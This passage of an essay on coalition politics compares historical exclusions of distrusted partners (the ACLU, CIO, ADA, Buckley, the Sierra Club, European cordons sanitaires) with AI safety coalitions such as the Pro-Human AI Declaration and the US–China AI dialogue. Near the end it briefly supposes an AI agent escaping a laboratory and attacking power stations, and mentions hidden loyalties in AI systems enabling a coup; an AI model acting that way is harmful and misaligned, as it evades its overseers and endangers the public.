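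The ACLU grew anyway, from just over 4,500 members and contributors in 1937 to about 30,000 members in 1955 and nearly 400,000 when Neuborne wrote. The civil rights movement, the Vietnam War and Watergate explain much of that growth, so it is weak evidence about whether the board was right. In 1976, twelve years after Flynn's death, the board revoked the policy and apologised to her.

### Liberals against Henry Wallace

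The founders of Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) avoided a trial by starting a new organisation. A few weeks before they met in January 1947, other liberals had formed the Progressive Citizens of America, which admitted Communists and later claimed 100,000 members. Its hero was Henry Wallace, Roosevelt's former vice-president. President Truman had dismissed him from the cabinet in 1946 for criticising the government's hard line towards the Soviet Union.

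The founders of Americans for Democratic Action included Eleanor Roosevelt, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and Hubert Humphrey, then mayor of Minneapolis. They refused to associate with Communists, fascists or people who sympathised with either. This rule excluded liberals who believed in elections but were willing to share a committee with Communists. Linz's later test would have classed such liberals as semi-loyal to democracy. Nobody lost a post because of the rule, since people who disliked it could join the Progressive Citizens of America instead.

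The break became much harsher when Wallace ran for president in 1948. Truman's advisers had recommended that prominent liberals lead the attack on Wallace, and ADA did so energetically. It bought newspaper advertisements that named major donors to his new Progressive Party and listed their links to groups the Attorney General considered subversive. A link could be as slight as having given money to Spanish refugees ten years earlier.

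Wallace won about 1.16 million votes, or 2.4 per cent, and carried no state. Truman won the election but lost New York by about 61,000 votes, while more than half a million people there voted for Wallace. A small group of excluded people can decide a close contest if they live in the right place. The Progressive Party dissolved in 1955. ADA never became a mass movement, but its influential members helped win a strong civil rights commitment from the Democratic convention in July 1948.

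Historians have changed their minds about the episode more than once. Liberals of the time, such as ADA co-founder Arthur Schlesinger Jr., believed that the break had saved liberalism from Stalinism. In the 1970s, Mary Sperling McAuliffe and others argued that ADA had helped make guilt by association respectable before Senator Joseph McCarthy used it against liberals. In his 2013 history of the Wallace campaign, Thomas Devine concluded that Communists did have great influence in it. Wallace quit his party in 1950 over the Korean War and later wrote that he had misjudged the Soviet Union. Even if ADA was right about the party's leaders, it may have wronged the donors whose names it published.

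ADA's members also stayed in a party with southern politicians who kept most Black citizens from voting. These politicians did far more than Wallace to reduce the democratic power of ordinary Americans. ADA fought them over civil rights, and some of them walked out of the 1948 convention. The liberals could do without Wallace, but they kept working with the remaining southerners because Democrats needed their votes to control Congress.

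### The unions the CIO expelled

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) could not break with its Communists as easily, because they ran some of its unions. The CIO was a federation that organised whole industries, including unskilled workers whom older unions had neglected. Communists had been among its hardest-working organisers in the 1930s. In 1947 the federal Taft–Hartley Act required union officers to swear that they were not Communists. If a union's officers refused, it could not appear on the ballot in the federally run elections where workers chose who would represent them.

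The CIO's president, Philip Murray, supported Truman and the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild western Europe, but several left-wing unions opposed the plan and supported Wallace. In November 1949, the CIO's convention expelled the United Electrical Workers (UE), one of its largest unions, along with the smaller Farm Equipment Workers. Delegates also let the executive board expel any union whose policies consistently served the Communist Party. After committee hearings, the CIO expelled nine more unions in 1950.

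The committees compared each union's resolutions and newspapers with the party's positions over the years. Many people opposed American entry into the war in 1940, and many supported the war after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. If a union reversed its position when the party did, both on the war and on other subjects, that was better evidence of outside control than agreement with Communists about wages. But the committees judged what union leaders did, and the penalty fell on all their members, most of whom were not Communists.

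The eleven unions had about a million members by common estimates, perhaps a fifth of the CIO's total. The CIO chartered a new electrical union to compete with the UE, and other unions also raided its membership. The UE had about half a million members in the late 1940s and well under 100,000 a decade later. It still exists, with about 25,000 members. The West Coast longshoremen's union remained the dominant union on the docks, but most of the other expelled unions shrank or merged into rivals.

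The split also helped employers. General Electric now faced competing unions and spent the 1950s making offers that it refused to negotiate. The UE and its rival did not combine effectively against the company until a strike that began in 1969. The CIO merged with the older American Federation of Labor in 1955, as the smaller partner. Unions' share of the American workforce peaked around 1954, so the expulsions did not make unions collapse immediately. But the expulsions may have done slower damage, because the expelled unions had included some of the most committed organisers of Black and women workers.

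Defenders of the purge said that Communist officers had deceived their own members, and that public hostility would have destroyed the CIO if it had kept them. The sociologists Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin challenged the first claim in *Left Out* (2003). They compared union constitutions and contracts, and found that unions with Communist leaders tended to be more democratic internally and to win terms more favourable to workers. Evidently, people who admired a foreign dictatorship could run a democratic union. This doesn't show whether they would have governed a country democratically, since union members could vote them out and they had no secret police.

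### Buckley and the John Birch Society

William F. Buckley edited *National Review*, the magazine he had founded in 1955 to bring American conservatives together. He had no convention or trial committee that could expel anyone, so he could only try to persuade his readers to reject Robert Welch, a retired candy manufacturer who had founded the anti-communist John Birch Society in 1958 and controlled it tightly. In a privately circulated manuscript, Welch had called President Eisenhower a conscious agent of the Communist conspiracy.

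In February 1962 Buckley published a long editorial against Welch. He had discussed the problem with Senator Barry Goldwater, whom many conservatives wanted as president, and both men knew that the society's members were among their most active supporters. So the editorial attacked Welch but praised many of his followers. Buckley thought Welch's basic mistake was to infer officials' intentions from the results of their actions. Because Communists had won in China, Welch concluded that American leaders must have wanted them to.

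Buckley assessed Welch's judgment and honesty, and hardly considered his attitude to democracy. He would have had trouble applying a democratic test, because in 1957 his magazine had argued that white southerners were entitled to keep political control even where Black people outnumbered them. By the definition used here, Buckley was himself an anti-democratic actor in 1957. He later said he had been wrong to oppose federal action on civil rights.

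*National Review* lost subscribers and donors over the editorial, but the John Birch Society suffered little visible harm. It kept growing and had perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 members by the mid-1960s. Its activists helped Goldwater win the Republican nomination in 1964, and he declined to disown them. *National Review* turned against the society as a whole only in October 1965, after Goldwater had lost 44 states. When Ronald Reagan ran for governor of California in 1966, he instead said that members who voted for him were accepting his views and that he was not accepting theirs, and he won easily.

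Conservatives later held up the break as a model of responsible leadership, saying that Buckley expelled the cranks and made Reagan's presidency possible. Recent historians doubt most of this account. Matthew Dallek's *Birchers* (2023) argues that the John Birch Society's ideas and methods survived its decline and helped to radicalise the Republican Party. In *Taking America Back* (2024), David Austin Walsh shows how closely Buckley's circle had worked with the far right, and treats the break as partial and reluctant. Revilo Oliver, for example, a classics professor and white supremacist, wrote for *National Review* in its early years and helped to found the society. He left it in 1966 after giving an antisemitic speech that embarrassed even Welch.

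The revisionists are more convincing about numbers, since the John Birch Society was larger three years after the purge and still exists today. The older account may still be right about reputation. After 1962, reporters and moderate voters could distinguish Buckley from Welch, which may have helped Buckley get a hearing in places where Welch never did.

### The Sierra Club election

The Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, left the question to its members. In 1998 they voted by about 60 per cent to 40 to stay neutral on immigration, but some continued to argue that population growth harmed the environment and that the club should support lower immigration. By 2004 these members had sympathisers on the fifteen-member board and were backing three outside candidates for the five open seats: Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado; David Pimentel, a Cornell scientist;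 and Frank Morris, who had directed the research foundation of the Congressional Black Caucus.

The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, warned that anti-immigration activists were attempting a hostile takeover of the club. It pointed to John Tanton, a founder of several anti-immigration groups who had once chaired the club's population committee. Websites hostile to immigration were urging their readers to join the club and vote. Paul Watson, an anti-whaling activist and sitting director, had told a conference in 2003 that his allies were three seats short of control. The challengers denied that they were racists or part of a plot. They sued over what they considered unfair treatment by the club's leaders, then dropped the case.

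Turnout rose to more than a fifth of the club's roughly 750,000 members, far above normal, and the leadership's candidates won all five seats by wide margins. The following year, members again refused, by a large majority, to support limits on immigration. The club expelled nobody, so members who wanted less immigration could stay, vote and try again. They had lost by so much that it was hard to claim a few officials had silenced them.

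Historians have written much less about this dispute than about the others. The label "anti-democratic" did not quite fit the challengers, who sought power through an election and lost. Their opponents mainly feared that outsiders would use the club's rules to change its purpose, a danger for any group with cheap membership and low turnout.

A donor had also influenced the outcome, though few members knew it. Months after the vote, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the investor David Gelbaum had given the club more than $100 million, and that in the mid-1990s he had told its director he would never give another dollar if it opposed immigration. There is no sign that Gelbaum's warning changed many members' votes, but it gave the leaders a strong reason to care how members voted.

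### Shutting parties out of government in Europe

European democracies have excluded radical parties often enough for researchers to compare results across countries. When mainstream parties refuse all cooperation with a radical party, political scientists call it ostracism or a *cordon sanitaire*. Most of the research concerns anti-immigration parties, not all of which are anti-democratic.

In *The Party as Pariah* (2007), Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug asked whether ostracism made such parties more extreme. They studied ten parties at several points in time, for a total of 28 observations. Parties that their rivals treated normally became more moderate, while ostracized parties stayed extreme. In a check based on experts' ratings, with only 15 observations, the two groups were slightly more than one point apart on the left–right scale. These results seemed to support the hope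 that responsibility makes radical parties more moderate.

Later evidence did not support that. In *Pariahs or partners?* (2015), Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn examined parties' policies on immigration and integration. Ostracised parties had changed little, but parties with a chance of office had not moderated either, and after 2000 they became just as radical as the ostracised ones. The two studies covered different years and measured different things, so a party could have moved towards the centre on taxes while becoming harsher about immigrants.

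Neither study could assign parties to the two treatments at random. *Parties beyond the pale*, which covers 31 western European anti-immigration parties, finds that other parties are more likely to ostracise a party if they do not need its help and can plausibly call its ideology unacceptable. Small, extreme parties therefore tend to be ostracised, so if ostracised parties are found to be extreme, their extremism may have led to the ostracism rather than resulted from it. The same problem affects the American cases, because ADA and the CIO's leaders also found it easiest to break with partners they thought they could spare.

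Effects on votes vary even more. Van Spanje and van der Brug later analysed eleven parties at four points in time and estimated that exclusion had helped the Flemish Bloc in Belgium, would have hurt the Danish Progress Party, and would have made little difference to most of the others. Van Spanje and Till Weber offered an explanation in *Does ostracism affect party support?* (2019) and tested it in a survey experiment on a representative Dutch sample.

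They reasoned that people vote for a radical party for at least two purposes. Someone who expects it to enter a coalition and change immigration law has less reason to vote for it if no other party will govern with it. Someone who wants to send the established parties an angry message may find the message stronger when those parties shun the party he votes for. Ostracism should therefore reduce the party's support in the first situation and increase it in the second, and the experiment confirmed this. CUNY, the New York university where Weber works, reports differences of up to 6.5 points on an 11-point scale, depending on the context. These differences come from survey answers, and real voters also hear about prices, scandals and wars.

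The effect of excluding a party also depends on what other parties do. Van Spanje's *The Parroting the Pariah Effect* finds that isolating a party while copying its policies reduces its vote on average, because voters who care about those policies can choose another party that offers them. Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi found no evidence that such a strategy worked in western European elections since 1976. Even where it does work, it can defeat the purpose of exclusion, because a mainstream party that keeps an excluded party out of office but adopts its plan to weaken the courts still brings that policy into government.

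Two recent studies use better comparisons. Kleider and Ruiz-Rufino's *The Electoral Effects of Excluding the Radical Right* examines Austria, where five of the nine states stopped guaranteeing every party above a certain size a share of the state government and switched to majority rule. This allowed other parties to exclude the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The study compares changes in the FPÖ's vote from 1980 to 2021 in states that switched and states that did not. The switch was associated with higher support for the FPÖ where other parties excluded it. The paper's summary does not give the size of the effect.

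In Germany, national parties refuse to cooperate with the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), but local councillors sometimes cooperate with it anyway. *Electoral Responses to Local Cooperations with Radical-Right Parties* (Heyna, Haas and colleagues, 2025) searched 24,000 press items and found 121 cases of cooperation in 46 eastern municipalities between 2019 and 2024. Most were practical, such as passing a motion with AfD votes. The AfD's support at the next local election was lower than it would otherwise have been, especially where people could easily learn of the cooperation. Local newspapers in these places wrote less about immigration and portrayed the AfD more as a normal party.

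These are early results from a seminar presentation, and one of the two statistical designs could use only 11 of the municipalities. They also seem to conflict with the evidence that respectability makes people readier to admit supporting the radical right, though both effects may be real. A voter can stop being ashamed of a party and also stop finding it exciting because it now deals with routine local issues such as road repairs. If more people came to regard the AfD's ideas as normal, a fall in its vote would be little comfort to anyone worried mainly about those ideas.

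Holding office can damage a radical party even more visibly. The Illiberalism Studies Program describes how the FPÖ won 27 per cent in 1999, entered government, broke apart in internal quarrels and lost heavily in 2002. But six years later the FPÖ and a party that had split from it won 28 per cent between them, and in 2024 the FPÖ came first in a national election. The other parties then governed without it. Excluding a party to protect democracy can weaken some citizens' belief in democracy. The University of Vienna's *When populists win but are excluded from power* finds that FPÖ voters who felt their party had lost became less satisfied with democracy after the coalition talks, partly because of a sense of unfairness.

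*The Price of Exclusion* (Kärnä, Meriläinen and Norell, 2024) points out that exclusion also becomes harder to sustain as a party grows, because its rivals need ever more unlikely coalitions to govern without it. DW's *What is the 'political firewall' against Germany's AfD?* (2026) reports increasing pressure on Germany's policy of excluding the AfD. The analyst Thorsten Benner, cited in the magazine *Prospect*, suggests that exclusion may help explain why the AfD has become more radical as it has become more popular, since it never has to carry out its promises. The causation could also run the other way, because a party's growing extremism gives others a reason to keep excluding it.

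### What the AI safety movement shares with these cases

The AI safety movement has no membership rolls, so it cannot hold a trial like Flynn's or a vote like the Sierra Club's. The closest precedents are Buckley, who could only tell readers what he thought, and ADA, which was founded as a separate organisation with a rule that everyone knew before joining. An individual institute can still copy the ACLU's resolution, which applied to people who governed the organisation but not to ordinary members. It would need to consider conduct as well as declared beliefs to avoid repeating the board's mistake of removing Flynn while keeping the secret Communists.

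The tests that worked best against Communists would work badly on most of the people the AI safety movement now argues about. The Communist Party had members, discipline and a political line that changed on known dates, so investigators could check whether someone followed that line. A nationalist who dislikes elections, or an executive who wants unchecked control of AI, may not take instructions from anyone. Steve Bannon has openly disagreed with Trump about AI, so he would pass the test that the CIO's committees applied to union newspapers, whatever his aims.

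Outside pressure was also much stronger in the 1940s. Congress was investigating liberal groups, and a union with Communist officers could lose its place on the ballot. An AI safety group that works with an unpopular partner may lose donors or staff, but no comparable law punishes it, so it has less excuse to act in a panic. The closest equivalent is pressure from funders. Gelbaum's private condition on his gifts to the Sierra Club resembles the limits that Good Ventures set in 2024, except that Good Ventures announced its policy and funds a much larger share of its field.

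The European results apply only partly to AI safety. Ostracism can hurt a party by denying it ministries, which AI safety groups don't control. A politician they exclude keeps his office, his voters and his grievance. Van Spanje and Weber's reasoning suggests that exclusion is most likely to help him in this situation, at least if he can present it to his followers as proof that an elite fears him. Exclusion would hurt him more if he needed something from the movement, such as technical advice on a bill he wanted to pass.

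Many people in the movement also believe they have only a few years before superintelligence arrives. The ACLU took 36 years to apologise to Flynn, and the electrical unions took about twenty years to combine against General Electric. A movement that expects superintelligence within five years might not have time to repair a mistaken expulsion, or to wait several elections for a radical partner to moderate. The CIO lost a million members within months, while any gain in public trust came slowly and is still disputed. On a short timetable, the early harm from exclusion therefore matters more than the later benefits.

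The exception is a partner who could do irreversible harm during those same few years, and none of these cases involved one. The expelled unions took members, buildings and funds, and Welch kept his mailing list, but none of them could have taken a method for making an army of machines obey one man.

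## Cooperating on one issue without wider partnership

A group can work with an ally it distrusts on a single demand and share nothing else. The group gains the ally's votes or audience without giving the ally much that could be misused later, such as unpublished research. Campaigners and governments often make such arrangements, but nobody in AI safety seems to have written rules for them, so the steps below are reconstructed from common practice.

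### The steps of a limited agreement

Suppose a safety group and a nationalist group both want Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful AI models. The safety group distrusts the nationalists because they have excused an attempt to overturn an election.

The two groups first write down exactly what they want, preferably as the text of a bill that specifies who runs the tests and who can overrule the testers. If they only call for "safe AI", each can later claim that almost any law meets the demand. A long list of demands is also risky, because a partner can privately give up one to get another.

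Next they agree how to behave while they work together. Each might promise not to claim the other's endorsement, and to oppose any version of the bill that lets the president overrule the testers. Both stay free to criticise each other on everything else. The safety group has to criticise its partner's excuses, because keeping quiet about them would make it semi-loyal in Linz's sense. These conditions are hardest to enforce against the most useful partners. If the nationalists can bring the votes of four Republican senators, the safety group will be tempted to overlook a lot until the vote is over.

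They also keep their money, staff, mailing lists and research apart, which is difficult when sharing would save effort or when one donor pays for both. Humans First instead put left and right in one organisation. Spitfire News reports that several of its organisers come from left-wing campaigns, while its director of conservative coalitions is Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump. According to the Associated Press, Kremer helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, though she did not storm the Capitol. One organisation may campaign better than two. But an organiser who could no longer work with a colleague would have to resign, whereas separate groups could stop coordinating.

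Someone then has to check that both sides keep their promises. Votes, speeches and declared donations are public, but a private conversation with the White House is not. Checking fails if nobody is responsible for it or if the only evidence is the partner's word.

Finally, the two groups need to settle when the agreement ends. It could expire when Congress votes, or earlier if either side breaks a stated condition. Leaving gets harder with time because each group has told its supporters that the other is worth working with.

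An agreement that expires when a bill passes may expire too early, because officials still have to enforce the law. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with chatbot companions. Spitfire News expects that companies would have to check adults' identities too. Nearly everyone at a Humans First meeting in Manhattan indicated they were worried about mass surveillance, yet the organisers were asking them to support a law that might require more of it. Spitfire News also complains that such laws need Democratic votes to pass, but that the left then rarely has a say in how Republican officials apply them. The two groups in the example could reduce this risk by writing limits on enforcement into the bill.

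### The New Orleans meeting

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the largest recent attempt by political opponents in the United States to cooperate on AI. It came out of a meeting of about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, writes that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. She dates the meeting to early January, but the event page of its host, the Future of Life Institute, gives 26 to 28 January. The page lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US, among many others.

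The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made it easier for a union official to agree with a conservative broadcaster's colleague. It also prevented members of these organisations from objecting to a compromise before their leaders had made it.

The hosts deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate earlier events about AI's effects on society because of their size and money. The institute's own 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI research, and the signatories and endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Several people who endorsed it now run companies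 that are racing each other.

So the institute excluded people because of their financial interests, without asking their views on elections. That made sense for a meeting meant to write rules for companies. The exclusion applied only to the drafting. The declaration's website now names Mustafa Suleyman, who was at DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, as one of its four most prominent signatories. It is reasonable to let people sign a text they were not allowed to help draft, since they cannot weaken it once it is finished.

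One signatory, the American Federation of Teachers, has gone further and dealt directly with an AI company. Axios reports that the union and its New York branch have an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The union gets a specific promise from Microsoft without inviting the company to help write the union's AI policy.

### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration contains 33 principles, according to the institute's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* gives the number as 34, perhaps because the event page prints one principle twice. The first signatories included Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the teachers' federation, the actors' union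 SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America. By late 2026, the website listed 908 people and 313 organisations.

At least 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved every position in the text, which is remarkable for a group that included Trump supporters and people who had drafted Sanders to run for president. But the institute had chosen people who were already unhappy with the industry, and many of the principles rule out outcomes without specifying who should prevent them. For instance, the text says that "AI monopolies" must be avoided, but not whether by breaking up companies, taxing them or building a public competitor.

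In the version on the event page, signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles, which is a weaker commitment than a reader might assume. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also supported the spirit of the principles in a separate statement, but it added demands such as stronger collective bargaining rights and refused to accept that the spread of AI was inevitable. Early reports, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, had named the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory, and Nguyen's article later carried a correction. Partners need to settle which organization each person is signing for before they announce anything.

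A partner can also change the meaning of a joint demand when presenting it to the public. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition by a campaign group that took part in New Orleans, begins with an attack on "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and says the rich want to become richer. Ekō is free to argue this, and many signatories would agree. But a conservative who signed to protect children from chatbots might find his name now supports a campaign against wealth.

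Judged as a limited agreement, the declaration does well on separation, because its signatories share no budget or staff, but it is much weaker on the other steps. It makes dozens of demands, sets no conditions on signatories' behaviour, and includes no process for checking that behaviour or removing a name. The teachers' union president, Randi Weingarten, described it to Nguyen as a starting point for an alliance that could pressure lawmakers. The declaration can work as a statement of shared aims without these safeguards, but it would need them if the signatories began to negotiate a bill together.

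### Whether signing screens anyone out

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes six principles on concentration of power. The one most relevant to democracy is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". The other five are that there should be no AI monopolies, that the benefits of AI should be shared, that AI companies should not get bailouts or regulatory exemptions, that developers should solve real problems, and that development should not irreversibly limit people's control over their future. Elsewhere, the declaration says that AI must be free from authoritarian interests and must not restrict speech, worship or association.

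Someone who wanted rulers to be unaccountable to voters could not honestly sign the whole declaration, but it covers only AI. A politician could follow every principle and still refuse to leave office after losing an election, because the declaration does not mention elections, courts or presidential term limits. It also says much more about companies than about governments. Joe Allen of Humans First told Nguyen that the participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the final text only forbids AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction. It does not discuss the possibility of AI replacing soldiers and police, or hidden loyalties in AI systems that could make a coup possible.

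Even the principle about democratic support is open to argument. Bannon called for executive action in September 2026 at the Future of Life Institute's own "Pro-Human Assembly", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). One could call a presidential order a unilateral government decree. Bannon could reply that voters elected the president, and that stopping a technology is different from deciding how it should transform society. The permanent ban that Sanders wants also goes beyond the declaration, which would end the prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it.

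The declaration therefore screens out almost nobody. Its sign-up form asks for a person's role and, if possible, an institutional email address, which confirm who they are but not what they have done. The best evidence of how much such signatures restrain people comes from the Asilomar principles, which did not stop their endorsers from joining the AI race.

The declaration probably lends some respectability to signatories who need it. Its website lists Bannon second, between the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, and the assembly then gave him a platform. However, his name may have brought the declaration more attention than he gained from it.

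The other signatories can also use a signature against a partner who breaks his commitment. If a politician signed and later backed a law that let one official control all advanced AI, they could quote his commitment back to him. This would embarrass him only if his followers cared. Nguyen reports that in the institute's polling, the principles against monopolies and control by a few were the least popular, though 69 per cent of respondents still supported them.

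### Britain invites China to Bletchley

Governments cannot choose their partners as freely as campaigners can. A campaign can succeed without any particular activist, but a limit on superintelligence will fail if a country with the chips and engineers to build it refuses to take part. Britain faced this problem when it organised the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it invited China.

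Several politicians from the governing Conservative Party objected. The former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and could not be trusted to keep any agreement made at the summit. The timing was also awkward, because newspapers had just reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Sunak answered that any serious strategy for AI required at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers.

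The government reduced the risk by limiting which sessions China could attend. Fortune (2023) quotes the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, who welcomed China's presence but said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions with like-minded countries. China sent a vice-minister and signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries. In it, the signatories warned that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments would help test new models before release.

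Truss's objection was strongest against sharing the details of those tests, which China did not receive. It was much weaker against a joint statement that required nothing of anyone, because the statement contained no promise for China to break. The invitation gave Beijing some prestige as a responsible AI power. In return, the other governments got China's signature on a warning about catastrophe. They also heard from Chinese academics who differed from their government. *Fortune*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that several of these academics had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than those in the summit's declaration.

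At later summits, democracies were not always more cooperative than China's dictatorship. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement on AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much more exclusive arrangement in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it could make surveillance and propaganda more effective. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.

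The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. Each new supporter would leave the remaining autocracies more isolated. Eventually even the strongest might prefer to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei called this an "entente" strategy, after the alliances that European powers formed before the First World War.

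Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied within days in *The Hopium Wars*. He mainly objected that the plan assumed the winner could control the AI it built. He argued that developers were closer to building AI that outperformed people at everything than to knowing how to control it, so a race would end in disaster whoever was ahead. He wanted the American and Chinese governments to stop their companies from building AI they could not control. Each government had a selfish reason to do so, he argued, because neither wanted to lose power to a machine. The two could then press the rest of the world to follow, while everyone kept benefiting from AI tools made for particular tasks.

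Amodei and Tegmark disagreed mainly about which problem people would solve first. If engineers learn to control superintelligence in time, whoever has it could dominate everyone else, so it matters a great deal whether that is a democracy. If they do not, Amodei's coalition would lose everything if it won the race. Tegmark's plan also has a weakness, because a government that sincerely feared losing control might still suspect that its rival would take the risk, and without inspections neither could be sure that the other would not.

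Amodei also judges governments by the kind of state they run today. A democracy that joined the coalition could later elect a leader who ignored its courts, and that leader would inherit its military lead. Amodei acknowledged that democracies need protection against abuses at home. But under his plan, the rest of the world would have no obvious way to check the coalition, because the plan's purpose is to make the coalition too strong to resist.

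In 2024 Tegmark wanted Washington and Beijing each to act in its own interest, and in 2026 he invited American political opponents to New Orleans on much the same reasoning. Amodei may have moved closer to Tegmark's view on the speed of development, since Anthropic's leaders were among those who called for a slowdown in September 2026. A slowdown would be hard to combine with a race for a decisive lead unless China slowed down too.

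### The US–China dialogue

By then, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, at a meeting in Washington in September 2026, to a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term is confusing because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, including systems far less capable than the superintelligence that safety campaigners fear.

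Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

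Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that China objected to the restrictions, but that Xi also asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes unusual warmth between the two men and a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

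The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". That wording leaves open what counts as major. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By 21 November 2026, neither government appeared to have announced a formal session of the new dialogue. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

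The United States and China are a fairly clear example of limited cooperation. They are discussing how to test AI models, even though the United States restricts China's access to chips and neither government approves of how the other rules. An alert channel can be useful even between enemies. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American power stations, the US government would want to know quickly that the Chinese government had not ordered the attack. But using the channel would require a government to admit an embarrassing failure, and nothing published so far describes a penalty for staying silent.

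Exchanging testing methods needs more care because they, like other safety research, can also help a government that wants dangerous systems. The pledge of human control does little for ordinary people's political power, since a government could keep a human in charge of every AI system it uses to watch its citizens. The dialogue might reduce the risk of war or of losing control of AI, but campaigners who also fear dictatorship would have to work against it separately.

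### Money from the Gulf

Taking a partner's money differs from making a joint demand because the two sides need to agree only on the price. In July 2025, *WIRED* published a leaked message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, both monarchies whose citizens cannot vote out their rulers. Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it, but he thought it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

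He argued that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals. He had hoped that AI companies would all refuse this money, but others had already taken it. He still opposed building large data centres in the region, because whoever controlled them would control part of the supply of AI, whereas investors who bought shares would receive profits but no such control. Anthropic had set a different limit in 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy managers were selling FTX's shares in the company. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, yet an Abu Dhabi state fund bought the largest portion, worth about $500 million.

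Amodei's distinction is valid but limited. A shareholder without a vote cannot order a company to build anything, but Amodei himself identified the main weakness, which is that a company expecting to need more money next year has a reason to please potential investors even if they have never asked for anything. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and to refuse if investors asked for them. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead the one after that, in February 2026. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, either fund asked for.

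An investment is also harder to end than a campaign alliance. A campaign can announce tomorrow that it no longer works with Bannon, but a company cannot easily take back shares it has sold, and the fund keeps its profits if the two fall out. The plan for a coalition of democracies complicates Amodei's case further. He wanted democracies to lead in AI so that autocracies could not dominate them, then accepted money from autocracies to keep an American company in the lead. The two positions are compatible if the money brings no influence.

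### How nuclear rivals checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union made binding agreements while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. They mostly promised things the other side could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where instruments abroad could detect them. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

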